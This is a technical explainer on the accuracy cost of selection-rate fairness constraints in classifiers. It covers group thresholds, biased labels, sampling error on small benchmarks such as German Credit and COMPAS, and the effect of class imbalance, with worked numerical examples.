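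For two groups and a covariance limit, data projection with an offset takes the least work. It needs one ordinary fit per tolerance, which either converges or visibly fails, and there is no multiplier or projection step to tune. R users can skip the algebra, since *Holistic Generalized Linear Models* (2022) describes a package that fits the covariance-constrained model directly and demonstrates it on the Adult dataset for a range of tolerances. If selection rates are still too far apart at zero covariance, multipliers are the better tool, because the group averages are already equal and projecting the data again won't help.

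## How much accuracy the constraint should be expected to cost

How much accuracy the employer loses depends on the data, not on the choice between multipliers and projection, since both can lead to the same classifier. The easiest case to work out is a classifier that never makes a mistake.

### The floor set by base rates

Suppose 2,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 620 of the men (31%) and 110 of the women (11%) have positive labels. A perfect classifier selects those 730 people. These proportions are close to those in the Adult dataset. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) reports that men make up 66.9% of Adult and that the base rates are 30.6% for men and 10.9% for women, although the column headings in its summary swap the two groups.

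A perfect classifier's selection rates equal the base rates, so the gap is 20 points, and any change to its decisions is an error. To close the gap, the employer can select 200 more women, none of whom has a positive label, or reject 400 men who do. Selecting women is cheaper because each woman is a thousandth of her group and each man only a two-thousandth of his. The 200 errors amount to 6.7% of the applicants. For any two groups, the cheapest correction changes decisions only in the smaller one, so

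lowest possible error with equal selection rates = smaller group's share × difference in base rates

No classifier can do better than this, because one that selects 310 women when only 110 have positive labels must misclassify at least 200 of them.

The 80% rule is less strict than equal rates. If the employer selects 31% of the men, it must select at least 248 women, which means 138 errors, or 4.6% of the applicants. With Adult's exact figures, the minimum error is 6.5% for equal rates and 4.5% for the 80% rule. Both minimums rise if the employer has exactly 730 places, because every additional woman then displaces a man. Equal rates would then move 133 places from men with positive labels to women with negative ones, for an error of 8.9%.

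### Why an imperfect classifier usually loses less

The floor applies to the classifier's total error, not to the error the constraint adds. A classifier that already misclassifies 15% of people may make few extra errors when its selection rates are equalised, because many of its predicted probabilities are close to the decision threshold.

Let η be the probability that a person with given features has a positive label. Selecting that person is an error with probability 1 − η, and rejecting them is an error with probability η. Reversing the more accurate decision therefore adds |2η − 1| expected errors, which is 0.9 when η is 0.95 and 0.2 when η is 0.6.

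The table spreads the same 3,000 applicants over five levels of probability. The base rates are still 31% and 11%.

| Probability of a positive label | Men | Women | Expected errors added by reversing one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 280 | 30 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 30 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 320 | 30 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 50 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 800 | 860 | 0.9 |

Without a constraint, the best classifier selects the top two rows. That is 24% of the men and 6% of the women, and it is wrong about 14.5% of the applicants. The cheapest way to close the 18-point gap has three stages:

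1. Select the 30 women at 0.4. This closes 3 points of the gap and adds 6 errors.
2. Reject the 200 men at 0.6. This closes 10 points and adds 40 errors.
3. Select the 50 women at 0.2. This closes the last 5 points and adds 30 errors.

Both rates are now 14%, and the 76 extra errors lower accuracy by 2.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the perfect classifier. Stopping at a ratio of 0.8 lowers this classifier's accuracy by 2.0 points. With equal rates, the perfect classifier is still more accurate, classifying about 93% of applicants correctly compared with about 83% for this one.

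Closing the gap by one point lowers accuracy by 0.07 points in the first stage, 0.13 in the second and 0.2 in the third. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves that the loss per point never shrinks as the gap narrows, provided the classifier is the best one possible at each gap. With a perfect classifier the loss per point stays constant, because every reversed decision adds one whole error.

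The correction that lost the least accuracy also reduced the number of people selected from 540 to 420. An employer with 540 places to fill would have to select 18% of each group, which would lower accuracy by 3.2 points.

An imperfect classifier can lose more accuracy than a perfect one if the gap between its selection rates is much larger than the difference in base rates. Suppose 80% of applicants are men, the base rates are 60% for men and 10% for women, and the features contain no information about the outcome beyond the applicant's sex. The best unconstrained rule selects every man and no woman, and is right 66% of the time. Any rule with equal selection rates is right only 50% of the time, so the constraint lowers accuracy by 16 points. A perfect classifier would lose at least 10 points.

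### The best rule when the classifier may use the group

In the example, the employer rejected the men closest to the boundary and selected the women closest to it. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that this is the best approach in general when the rates have to be exactly equal. They studied which defendants to detain before trial to prevent the most crime. Without the constraint, a single risk threshold is best. When the same share of every group must be detained, it is best to detain the riskiest people in each group, which means setting a separate threshold for each.

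Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, extended the result to limits that allow some disparity. Zeng and colleagues give the thresholds explicitly. If p_men and p_women are the groups' shares and men have the higher selection rate, the most accurate rule within a limit on the gap selects

men with η > 1/2 + t/(2p_men) and women with η > 1/2 − t/(2p_women)

where t is the smallest number that brings the gap within the limit. (The version in their corollary for selection rates omits the 2 in the denominator, but their general theorem includes it.) With shares of two thirds and one third, t = 0.25 gives thresholds of 0.69 for men and 0.125 for women, which select the 14% of each group found above. The women's threshold moves exactly twice as far as the men's, because there are half as many women and each reversed decision closes twice as much of the gap. 

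Like the multipliers in the earlier sections, t measures the accuracy lost by closing the gap one more point. In the example, it was 0.2 for the last women selected and would be 0.3 for the next. Lipton and colleagues show that a limit on the ratio gives a rule of the same form with different thresholds. Under the 80% rule, the men's shift uses 0.8t in place of t.

For a logistic regression, a threshold on the probability is equivalent to a cut-off on the score. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) write the rule this way in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*. In the example, the cut-offs are 0.79 for men and −1.95 for women. The gap never increases as t rises, so a binary search finds t without refitting the model.

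All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. Sakata and Fukuchi argue that adjusting a finished model often gives a poor trade-off and that training under the constraint does better. Xian and Zhao (2024) acknowledge in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* that adjusting a finished model does worse on some constructed problems, but they cite an empirical study in which it did better on real data. The disagreement is largely about how good the original probabilities are, which an employer can check by comparing them with outcomes in each group.

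Group thresholds remain the standard starting point for theory, including in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026). Using them is explicit disparate treatment by an employer, so their main use may be as a benchmark for the most accuracy a lawful classifier could keep.

### What it costs not to see the group

A classifier that can't use sex has to apply one rule to everybody. Menon and Williamson derived the most accurate such rule, and Zeng and colleagues give it in the notation used here. If h is the probability that someone with these features is a woman, the rule selects people with

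η > 1/2 + (t/2) × [(1 − h)/p_men − h/p_women]

This threshold is the average of the two group thresholds, weighted by the person's chance of belonging to each group given their features. At t = 0.25, the threshold is 0.41 for someone whose features make them equally likely to be male or female. It is 0.63 for a woman whose features indicate a 90% chance of being male, although the rule is meant to help women, and 0.18 for a man whose features indicate a 90% chance of being female.

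Lipton and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind is never more accurate than group thresholds that produce the same two selection rates. Group thresholds select the women with the highest probabilities. Any other rule that selects the same number of women replaces some of them with women who have lower probabilities. Rejecting a woman with a probability of 0.6 to select one with a probability of 0.3 adds 0.6 expected errors and doesn't change the women's selection rate. The same applies to men.

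The reshuffling shows up in their simulated hiring data, where past hiring depended only on work experience. Men averaged about 11 years of experience and women about 5, and women had longer hair on average. Zafar and colleagues' covariance method brought the hiring rates close together by giving weight to hair length. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough. The curvature formula from the previous section would favour hair length, because it differs between the groups and has little effect on the log loss.

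Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. The real admission rates for men and women were almost equal, so they simulated discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. The covariance method reversed 43 admissions, including those of five women, and couldn't raise the ratio above 77.6%. Group thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and nearly 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that the constraint favoured applicants in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in subfields such as machine learning.

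The reshuffling can also occur without the covariance constraint. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) shows that even the most accurate group-blind rule can reverse the order of two people in the same group.

A linear classifier is at a further disadvantage when it cannot use sex as a feature. If it could, the solver could raise every woman's score by the same amount by changing one weight, which would preserve the ranking among women. With squared-error loss, the covariance constraint would change only that weight and the intercept. Without sex, the solver has to change the weights on other features, and each change reorders women. Omitting sex reduces accuracy less when the remaining features predict it better, and a flexible enough model could then reproduce the group thresholds exactly. Lipton and colleagues argue that the law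 should treat such a model with as much suspicion as one that uses sex openly.

### Two different trade-off curves

Zafar and colleagues' Pareto guarantee applies to log loss and covariance, not to an employer's plot of test accuracy against the disparate impact ratio.

Eight people are enough to show this. Groups A and B each have two people with positive labels and two with negative ones.

| | A, positive labels | A, negative labels | B, positive labels | B, negative labels |
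|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from classifier P | 1, 1 | 0.1, −2.1 | 2.1, −0.1 | −1, −1 |
| Scores from classifier Q | 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

| | Log loss per person | Covariance | Accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier P | 0.37 | 0 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Classifier Q | 0.39 | 0.125 | 100% | 1 |

P is better than Q on both quantities in the training problem but worse on both that matter to the employer. The log loss is nearly the same for a score of 0.1 as for one of −0.1, while accuracy and the selection rate depend entirely on whether the score is above or below zero.

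As the engineer tightens the tolerance, test accuracy may rise over some range or the ratio may fall, and neither means that the solver has failed. Another method can also beat the covariance constraint on accuracy and ratio without contradicting the guarantee. Menon and Williamson's alternative fits one logistic regression to the label and another to the sensitive attribute, then combines the two probabilities in the group-blind rule above. With this method, changing the tolerance requires no refitting. On German Credit, it was generally competitive with the covariance method.

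Projecting probabilities involves a similar mismatch. Xian and Zhao note that staying as close as possible to the original probabilities may not serve accuracy.

### When the constraint can raise accuracy

If the recorded labels are biased, a constraint can lower agreement with them and still make the decisions more accurate.

Suppose half of the 2,000 men and half of the 1,000 women are qualified, and the features show exactly who is. Past managers recorded 300 of the 500 qualified women as unqualified, regardless of their features. Only 40% of the qualified women have positive labels, so the classifier that best fits the records rejects every woman. Under equal selection rates, a classifier that rejects every woman must also reject every man, which would add 1,000 errors. The best constrained classifier therefore selects all the qualified people.

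| | Errors against recorded labels | Errors against correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 200 (6.7%) | 500 (16.7%) |
| Equal selection rates | 300 (10%) | 0 |

A benchmark that uses the recorded labels would report that the constraint costs 3.3 points of accuracy. In fact it gains 16.7.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove a general result of this kind for equality of opportunity, the requirement of equal selection rates among people with positive labels. In their model, the best classifier selects the same share of both groups, and the true labels disagree with it at the same rate e in each. The training data then lose some of group B's positive examples at random, or record some of them as negative. If B's share of the population is b and a fraction k of its positive examples remain in the data, the constrained classifier is the best one whenever

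(1 − b)(1 − 2e) + b[(1 − e)k − e] > 0

This holds for every k if B is less than half of the population and e is below one third. The constraint works because losing examples at random doesn't change the share of B's positive examples that the best classifier selects, so that classifier still satisfies the requirement on the biased data.

Equal selection rates are less reliable. If half of the men and half of the women are qualified, but half of the qualified women are missing from the training data, the best classifier on those data selects half of the men and a third of the women. Raising the women's rate to match the men's makes the classifier select a quarter of the unqualified women as well, so among real applicants it would select 62.5% of the women and 50% of the men.

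Blum and Stangl say that requiring equal selection rates has similar limitations when the labels are only flipped, but they don't prove it, and it doesn't seem to hold in their model. Flipping labels doesn't change anyone's features, so the best classifier still selects equal shares of both groups. Working through the errors gives the same condition as for equality of opportunity, and the example in the table satisfies it.

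These results rely on strong assumptions: equal true base rates, equal noise in both groups, unlimited data, and a classifier that knows or can infer the group. Logistic regression may also be unable to represent the best classifier. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) addresses this limitation by extending the theorem to any class of classifiers whose most accurate member is fair and meets a robustness condition.

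Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, used simulation to test how fairness affects accuracy when labels are biased, since real datasets rarely include the correct labels. They treated the labels in COMPAS as correct, removed records until both groups had the same base rate, and then added bias to the training labels. They measured accuracy by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Fairer classifiers scored higher on the correct labels, and more so as the bias grew, but sometimes scored lower on the biased labels. When the original, unequal base rates were kept, the constraint lowered accuracy until the label bias became large.

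They also studied training data that under-represented positive examples from the protected group. Methods that enforced equal rates on the training data overcorrected, as in the example of the missing women. Enforcing equal rates on unlabelled data from the real population kept the ratio close to 1 and improved accuracy. An employer can do the same with the covariance constraint. The kⱼ depend only on features and group membership, so the employer can compute them from recent applicants whose labels are not yet known.

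Ordinary benchmarks can't reveal either kind of gain because they split one dataset at random, so the test set comes from the same population as the training set and was labelled by the same people. Measuring the gain would require a test set labelled differently, for instance by reviewers who regrade a sample of old applications without seeing the applicants' names or sex.

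## How small datasets distort the comparison

With a small test set, it is easy to miss an accuracy loss of one or two points, and just as easy to find one that doesn't exist. Some of the most popular benchmarks are small. German Credit has 1,000 people, and a dataset built from the firefighters' exam in *Ricci v. DeStefano* has 118.

Setting aside 30% of German Credit for testing leaves 300 people on whom to compare classifiers. The data is usually read as covering 310 women and 690 men out of 1,000 people, so the test set has about 93 women and 207 men. A random split that ignores sex will usually put between 80 and 106 women in the test set.

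### Standard errors of the accuracy, the gap and the ratio

A standard error is the typical distance between a measured figure and the true one. In 95% of samples, the measured figure falls within about two standard errors (more exactly, 1.96) of the truth. For an accuracy a measured on n people,

standard error of accuracy = √[a(1 − a)/n]

If a classifier's true accuracy is 75%, the standard error of its accuracy on a test set of 300 people is 2.5 percentage points, so the measured accuracy could easily be anywhere from 70% to 80%. The low end of that range is no better than granting credit to everyone in the German Credit dataset, which would be right 70% of the time.

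For the other two measures, let r_w and r_m be the selection rates of women and men, and n_w and n_m their numbers in the test set:

standard error of the gap = √[r_w(1 − r_w)/n_w + r_m(1 − r_m)/n_m]

standard error of the log ratio = √[(1 − r_w)/(n_w r_w) + (1 − r_m)/(n_m r_m)]

The second formula uses the natural logarithm of the ratio of the women's rate to the men's because the ratio itself is lopsided, with a minimum of 0 and no maximum. On the log scale, ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equally far from parity.

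The table applies both formulas to a classifier that truly selects both sexes at the same rate.

| 93 women, 207 men | True rate 70% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 5.7 points | 3.7 points |
| Gap in 95% of test sets | within 11.2 points of 0 | within 7.3 points of 0 |
| Standard error of the log ratio | 0.082 | 0.375 |
| Ratio in 95% of test sets | 0.85 to 1.17 | 0.48 to 2.08 |
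| Chance of failing the 80% rule | under 1% | about 55% |

At the lower selection rate, the estimate of the gap becomes more precise, but the estimate of the ratio becomes much less precise. The classifier selects about nine of the 93 women, so selecting one more or one fewer changes the ratio by roughly a tenth. Selection rates this low are common when positive labels are rare.

The same formula gives an interval around an observed ratio. In the hiring example, where 45 of 300 women and 210 of 700 men were selected, the ratio is 0.5 and the standard error of its logarithm is 0.149. The 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 0.67, so chance can't plausibly explain why that classifier fails the 80% rule.

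### Why equal rates look unequal

The disparate impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one, so it never exceeds 1. If the true ratio is 1, sampling error can only push the reported value down. Observed rates of 8% for women and 10% for men give 0.8, as do 10% for women and 8% for men.

If the log ratio is normally distributed around zero with standard error σ, the average reported ratio is

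2 · e^(σ²/2) · Φ(−σ)

where Φ(−σ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −σ. For the German Credit test set this gives 0.94 when the true rates are 70% and 0.76 when they are 10%. In the second case, a classifier with exactly equal selection rates would fail the 80% rule on average.

Averaging over more splits doesn't remove the bias, because the ratio from each split is too low. Zafar and colleagues averaged the p%-rule over five splits. Their Adult test sets had about 13,600 people, so the bias was small. If both groups had a true rate of 20%, the average ratio would be about 0.97 instead of 1. Absolute gaps are also biased. In the first column of the table, the average absolute gap would be 4.6 points, although the true gap is zero. Agarwal and colleagues report the largest absolute deviation of any group's rate from the overall rate, which is also never negative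 and tends to grow with the number of groups.

This bias mainly affects constrained classifiers. A classifier close to parity will have its ratio flipped by chance about half the time, but this will almost never happen to one with a true ratio of 0.5. A benchmark therefore understates the effect of a constraint, especially for methods that select few people.

Researchers can avoid this distortion by fixing the direction of the comparison in advance. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) always divide the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's, and they keep the sign of the gap so that a skew in either direction stays visible. A researcher can average the signed gaps or the log ratios over all the splits before converting the result to a p%-rule.

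### Why a constraint met in training fails in testing

Suppose an engineer trains on the other 700 people in German Credit, 217 women and 483 men, and adjusts one number until exactly 70% of each group is selected. Because the training set is itself a sample, the true selection rates will typically differ by about 3.7 points. The test set adds its own standard error of 5.7 points, which brings the combined standard error to 6.8. The test gap can therefore be as large as 13 points in either direction, although the training gap was zero.

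A safety margin helps less than one might expect. If the engineer trains to a ratio of 0.85 to satisfy an 80% rule, and the model selects 70% of the men, the ratio will still fall below 0.8 in about 30% of test sets of this size. The error can be larger in a model with many weights, because the solver has more ways to satisfy the constraint by fitting peculiarities of the training sample.

Donini and colleagues prove a bound that covers this. Let B(n) be the largest likely difference between a training average over n people and the true average, for any classifier in the family. For linear classifiers with bounded weights, B(n) shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. If the engineer wants a true gap of at most ε and sets the training tolerance to ε + B(n_w) + B(n_m), then with high probability

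true gap ≤ ε + 2[B(n_w) + B(n_m)]

The constraint is equality of opportunity, so n_w and n_m are the numbers of people with positive labels in each group. The classifier's average loss, by contrast, is within 2B(n) of the best achievable, where n is the total number of people.

Agarwal and colleagues reach the same conclusion for selection rates. For most families of classifiers, the error in estimating a group's selection rate is inversely proportional to the square root of that group's size, apart from logarithmic factors, while the error in estimating accuracy depends on the size of the whole dataset. A classifier can therefore be nearly as accurate on test data as on training data but satisfy the constraint only on the training data.

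Both theorems widen the training tolerance to allow for sampling error, so that an unlucky sample doesn't rule out the best truly fair classifier. But an employer who has to comply with a limit needs a training tolerance stricter than that limit. Neither theorem gives a usable number, because the constants are unspecified or very conservative. The theorems are most useful for comparing groups.

Zafar and colleagues ran into the problem on Adult when they used race as the sensitive attribute. Only 0.8% of the people, about 360 of 45,222, have the race value "Other". By the square-root rule, the error for this group is about 11 times that for the whole dataset. As the covariance limit tightened, selection rates became nearly equal for every race except "Other". Zafar and colleagues say the group is too small to estimate the covariance accurately.

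The small sample probably explains part of the gap in selection rates. A 30% test set contains about 109 people from the group, and if their true selection rate were 20%, the observed rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. But groups with equal mean scores can have different selection rates even in an unlimited sample, so more data might not have closed the gap completely.

### Results across random splits

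Friedler and colleagues compared four fairness methods and four ordinary classifiers on five datasets. They ran each algorithm on ten random splits, training on two thirds of the data and testing on the rest. Fairness measures varied so much between splits that the researchers recommend never relying on a single split.

When Friedler and colleagues used the covariance method to reduce the disparity between men and women in Adult, it offered potentially the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but its disparate impact ratio had a large standard deviation across the splits. The variation was much larger when they tried to correct for race and sex together than for either alone.

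Sampling error in the test set can explain only some of this spread. Their version of Adult had 30,162 people, so each test set had about 10,000. With selection rates near 20%, chance differences between test sets would give the ratio a standard deviation of about 0.04. Any spread well beyond that must come from training, for example from a solver that stops too early or a tolerance that suits some splits better than others.

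*Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) found less instability. Across ten random splits of Adult, each fairness method's accuracy and fairness generally varied little, with rare exceptions. It also trained the methods on samples of 100 to 36,000 people, and sample size made little difference to most methods' balance of accuracy and fairness. The test with random splits used only Adult, one of the larger benchmarks, so it is not evidence that results on German Credit are stable.

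Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, looked at how much the decisions about individual people change. They split each dataset ten times. For every split they drew 101 new training sets by bootstrapping, which means sampling people from the original training set with replacement, and fitted a model to each. They then calculated self-consistency, the chance that two of these models agree about a given person. If B₀ models reject someone and B₁ select them, out of B in all,

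self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

If 90 of 100 models select a person, that person's self-consistency is 0.82, and an even split gives about 0.5. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the test subjects scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. For that quarter, the decision depended on which people were in the training set.

Without any fairness method, logistic regression on COMPAS gave average false positive rates of 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, a difference of 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the splits. Individual models had very different error rates for the two groups, but these differences largely cancelled out in the average. Cooper and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks are close to fair before anyone intervenes, and that many reported disparities come from testing only a few models.

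The finding is a good reason to distrust disparities measured on one model. It is much weaker evidence about disparate impact, because Cooper and colleagues compared error rates, which can be equal when selection rates are not. An average also describes a collection of models, whereas an employer usually deploys one, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single model that achieves the average disparity. They propose instead an ensemble that abstains when its members disagree too much. On COMPAS, the simple version of this ensemble had a 3.0-point gap in false positive rates, slightly larger than that of the individual models.

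German Credit needed far more computation. Cooper's thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), reports results from 1,000 splits with 1,001 random forests each, or about a million models. The error estimates became stable only after an enormous number of runs, and were then statistically equal across groups. Papers that report only one or five splits of the same dataset give much noisier estimates.

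Training itself can add randomness. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) traces most of the run-to-run variation in neural networks' fairness to the order in which training shuffles the data. The last few gradient updates strongly influence the fairness score, whatever happened earlier in training. Logistic regression with a covariance constraint avoids this variation if the solver runs to the optimum, because every run on the same data then produces the same scores. Results still vary between runs if the engineer uses small random batches and stops early.

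Methods that set group thresholds after training must also estimate them from data. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, warn that with small samples the estimated constraints may have no solution, and that the estimates can be highly sensitive to noise. Their warning is about combining several fairness requirements, not about a single limit on the selection-rate gap.

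### Faults in COMPAS that more data would not fix

The label in COMPAS records whether a defendant was arrested again within two years. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, point out that re-arrest is a poor measure of reoffending because policing differs between neighbourhoods, so the error is correlated with race. Prior arrests, used as a feature, have the same problem. A larger sample would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this bias.

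The follow-up period is also inconsistent. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the journalists who assembled the data applied a two-year cut-off to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had. Someone screened too recently to have been followed for two years was dropped if they had no new arrest, and kept if they had one. The dataset therefore contains too many reoffenders, and the base rates that determine the loss in accuracy are too high.

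Researchers use different subsets of the COMPAS dataset. Friedler and colleagues worked with 6,167 people, while Agarwal and colleagues had 7,918 after restricting the data to Black and white defendants. Two papers can report different accuracies for the same method because they filtered the records differently.

Bao and colleagues also describe papers that treat a prediction of high risk as the favourable outcome only because the dataset codes it as positive. This matters a lot for the disparate impact ratio. If a classifier labels 50% of one group and 30% of another as high risk, the ratio of the high-risk rates is 0.6, but the ratio of the low-risk rates is 50/70, or 0.71, even though the difference between the groups is 20 percentage points in both cases.

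Bao and colleagues advise against using COMPAS as a generic test of new fairness methods, and suggest well-designed simulations for papers that don't concern criminal justice. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) is slightly less critical. It credits the dataset with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness, but warns that an algorithm's true fairness may differ considerably from its fairness as measured on biased data.

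### The missing sex variable in German Credit

German Credit records sex only in a column that combines it with marital status. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, lists code A92 as "female : divorced/separated/married" and A93 as "male : single". Researchers derive sex from these codes. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) does this too, and reports that sex is the protected attribute in all the studies it covers.

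The code table for the German Credit data is wrong. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, explains that single men and non-single women share one code, so nobody can recover sex from the personal-status column. The 310 "women" in the standard analysis include both groups.

Mixing the groups makes any real disparity look smaller. Suppose 40% of the 310 people recorded as women are men and everyone else is correctly classified. A true selection-rate gap of 10 points would then appear as 6. Equalizing selection rates between the recorded groups does not necessarily equalize them between men and women, so a finding of equality is hard to interpret. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes that fairness papers still extract sex from this column.

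Age is recorded properly, but Friedler and colleagues divide people at 25 because an earlier analysis found that this cut-off gave the greatest potential for discrimination. If someone tries several cut-offs in 1,000 records and keeps the one with the largest disparity, that disparity will be partly due to chance. It will tend to shrink in a new sample whether or not anyone constrains the classifier.

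The records also date from 1973 to 1975. The sample deliberately includes a much higher share of bad credits than the bank's customers had, so its base rates, selection rates and accuracy losses don't describe any real group of applicants.

### Separating the accuracy cost from chance

A comparison is more reliable when every method gets the same version of the data. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, found that minor differences in data preparation or splitting can change results significantly. In Friedler and colleagues' tests, merging all non-white groups into one made the support vector machine versions of one method consistently more accurate.

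1. Test both classifiers on the same people and analyse the paired differences.
2. Put a bootstrap interval around each difference.
3. Repeat the whole comparison, including the choice of tolerance, on many random splits.

Pairing helps because the two classifiers agree about most people, and those people contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy. Let m be the share of test subjects about whom the classifiers disagree, and d the difference in accuracy. Then

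standard error of d = √[(m − d²)/n]

Suppose the classifiers disagree about 30 of the 300 people, and the unconstrained one classifies 18 of them correctly. It is 2 percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate test sets would give a standard error of 3.5 points. Even the 95% confidence interval from the paired comparison, about −1.6 to 5.6 points, includes zero.

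By the same arithmetic, if five methods are equally accurate and each pair disagrees on about 10% of people, the best score on a 300-person test set will on average beat the worst by about 3 percentage points by chance.

For the bootstrap, the researcher draws 93 women and 207 men, with replacement, from the original test set, keeping each person's two decisions together. They calculate both classifiers' accuracies, gaps and ratios on this new test set, always with the same group's rate in the numerator of the ratio, and record the differences between the classifiers. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences form the interval. This interval captures only the uncertainty from the test set. To include uncertainty from the training data, the researcher has to resample that data too and refit both models each time, as Cooper and colleagues did.

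Repeated splits show how much a result depends on how the data are divided, but they add no new data. Two random 70% training sets share about 70% of their members, so dividing the standard deviation across k splits by √k makes the standard error too small. A common correction multiplies the variance across splits by 1/k + n_test/n_train instead of 1/k. For ten 70/30 splits, this makes the standard error 2.3 times as large as the uncorrected one.

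The tolerance needs to be chosen with the same care. If the engineer tries eleven covariance limits and keeps the loosest one that meets the target on a small validation set, that limit will often have passed by luck. Cross-validation inside the training data, which uses each person for validation once, gives a steadier choice. Cooper and colleagues warn that even cross-validation is unreliable when it relies on a few highly variable models, so it is worth repeating with different splits of the data.

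### How large the test set has to be

To have an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy cost of d at the usual 5% significance level, a paired comparison needs about

n = 7.85 × (m − d²)/d²

people, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The table gives the numbers for a cost of one point.

| Share of people on whom the classifiers disagree | Test set needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 |
| 5% | 3,900 |
| 10% | 7,800 |
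| 20% | 15,700 |

When the constraint closes a large gap, the two classifiers can realistically disagree on around 10% of people. In the earlier example with 3,000 applicants, the classifier reversed 280 decisions, or 9%, to equalize the selection rates. If the two classifiers were tested on separate sets and had accuracies near 75%, each set would need about 29,000 people.

The test sets that Zafar and colleagues drew from Adult and Bank Marketing, with about 13,600 and 12,400 people, are large enough for all but the last row. A third of Friedler and colleagues' COMPAS data is about 2,050 people, which is enough only if the constraint changes very few decisions. German Credit is too small in every case, even if cross-validation tests each of its 1,000 people once. If the constrained and unconstrained models disagree on 10% of 300 test subjects, the smallest reliably detectable accuracy loss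 is about 5 percentage points.

Measuring the selection-rate gap takes a similar number of people. If men and women are both selected at rates near 20% and a third of the people are women, measuring the gap to within 2 percentage points requires about 2,300 women and 4,600 men. Cooper and colleagues released a cleaned version of US mortgage application data that easily exceeds these requirements, with 244,107 records for New York and 576,978 for Texas in 2017 alone.

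## How class imbalance distorts the comparison

A dataset has class imbalance when one label is much rarer than the other, and group imbalance when one group is much smaller than the other. *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (2022) reports both, with people grouped by sex. In COMPAS, the two labels are almost equally common, at 1.22 to 1, but men outnumber women 4.17 to 1. In Adult, the labels are less balanced, at 3.18 to 1, and men outnumber women by only 2.02 to 1.

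Class imbalance makes a classifier with no skill look accurate. It also pushes selection rates towards 0% or 100%, where the ratio of the groups' rates and the gap between them differ most as measures of disparity. Group imbalance gives the smaller group little weight in overall accuracy and affects whose decisions a constraint changes.

### The constant classifier

A classifier that gives everyone the same decision has no selection-rate gap, and its accuracy equals the share of people with the more common label. The table compares that share with the results of an ordinary logistic regression in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, which used one 70/30 split per dataset. *FairRF* (2026) still uses four of these five datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on positive labels and its accuracy on negative labels, so a constant classifier always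 scores 50%.

| Dataset | Commoner label | Constant classifier's accuracy | Logistic regression's accuracy | Logistic regression's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | Passed the bar exam | 89.0% | 90.7% | 62.6% |
| Bank Marketing | No term deposit | 88.3% | 88.6% | 57.2% |
| Adult | $50,000 or less | 75.2% | 78.6% | 62.5% |
| German Credit | Good risk | 70.0% | 69.7% | 57.1% |
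| COMPAS | No new arrest | 54.5% | 64.1% | 63.0% |

On German Credit, the error rates in the survey imply that the model classified 209 of the 300 test subjects correctly. The test set also contained 209 good risks, so granting credit to everyone would have been just as accurate.

The constant classifier also limits how much accuracy a constraint can remove. It satisfies every limit on the selection-rate gap, so the most accurate classifier within a limit is at least as accurate as the constant one. For this model on Bank Marketing, that caps the loss at about a quarter of a percentage point. A tiny reported loss on Bank Marketing may therefore show only that the unconstrained model was barely more accurate than the constant classifier.

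On three other datasets in the survey, logistic regression became a constant classifier without any constraint. It predicted that no credit card client would default and that no diabetes patient would return to hospital within 30 days, and it gave every student in an Open University dataset the positive label. Its balanced accuracy was 50% on each dataset. The survey describes these three datasets as having the "best value" of statistical parity, another name for the selection-rate gap.

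Lohaus and colleagues included a constant classifier among their baselines. On Adult, their unconstrained linear model had an error of 19% and a parity gap of 25 points. All four linear methods that aimed for parity reduced the gap to zero, but their error was 24%, the same as the constant classifier's. With the more flexible kernel, SearchFair and the method of Cotter and colleagues got within two points of parity, also with an error of 24%. The other two methods kept their error at 18% but left a gap of about 20 points.

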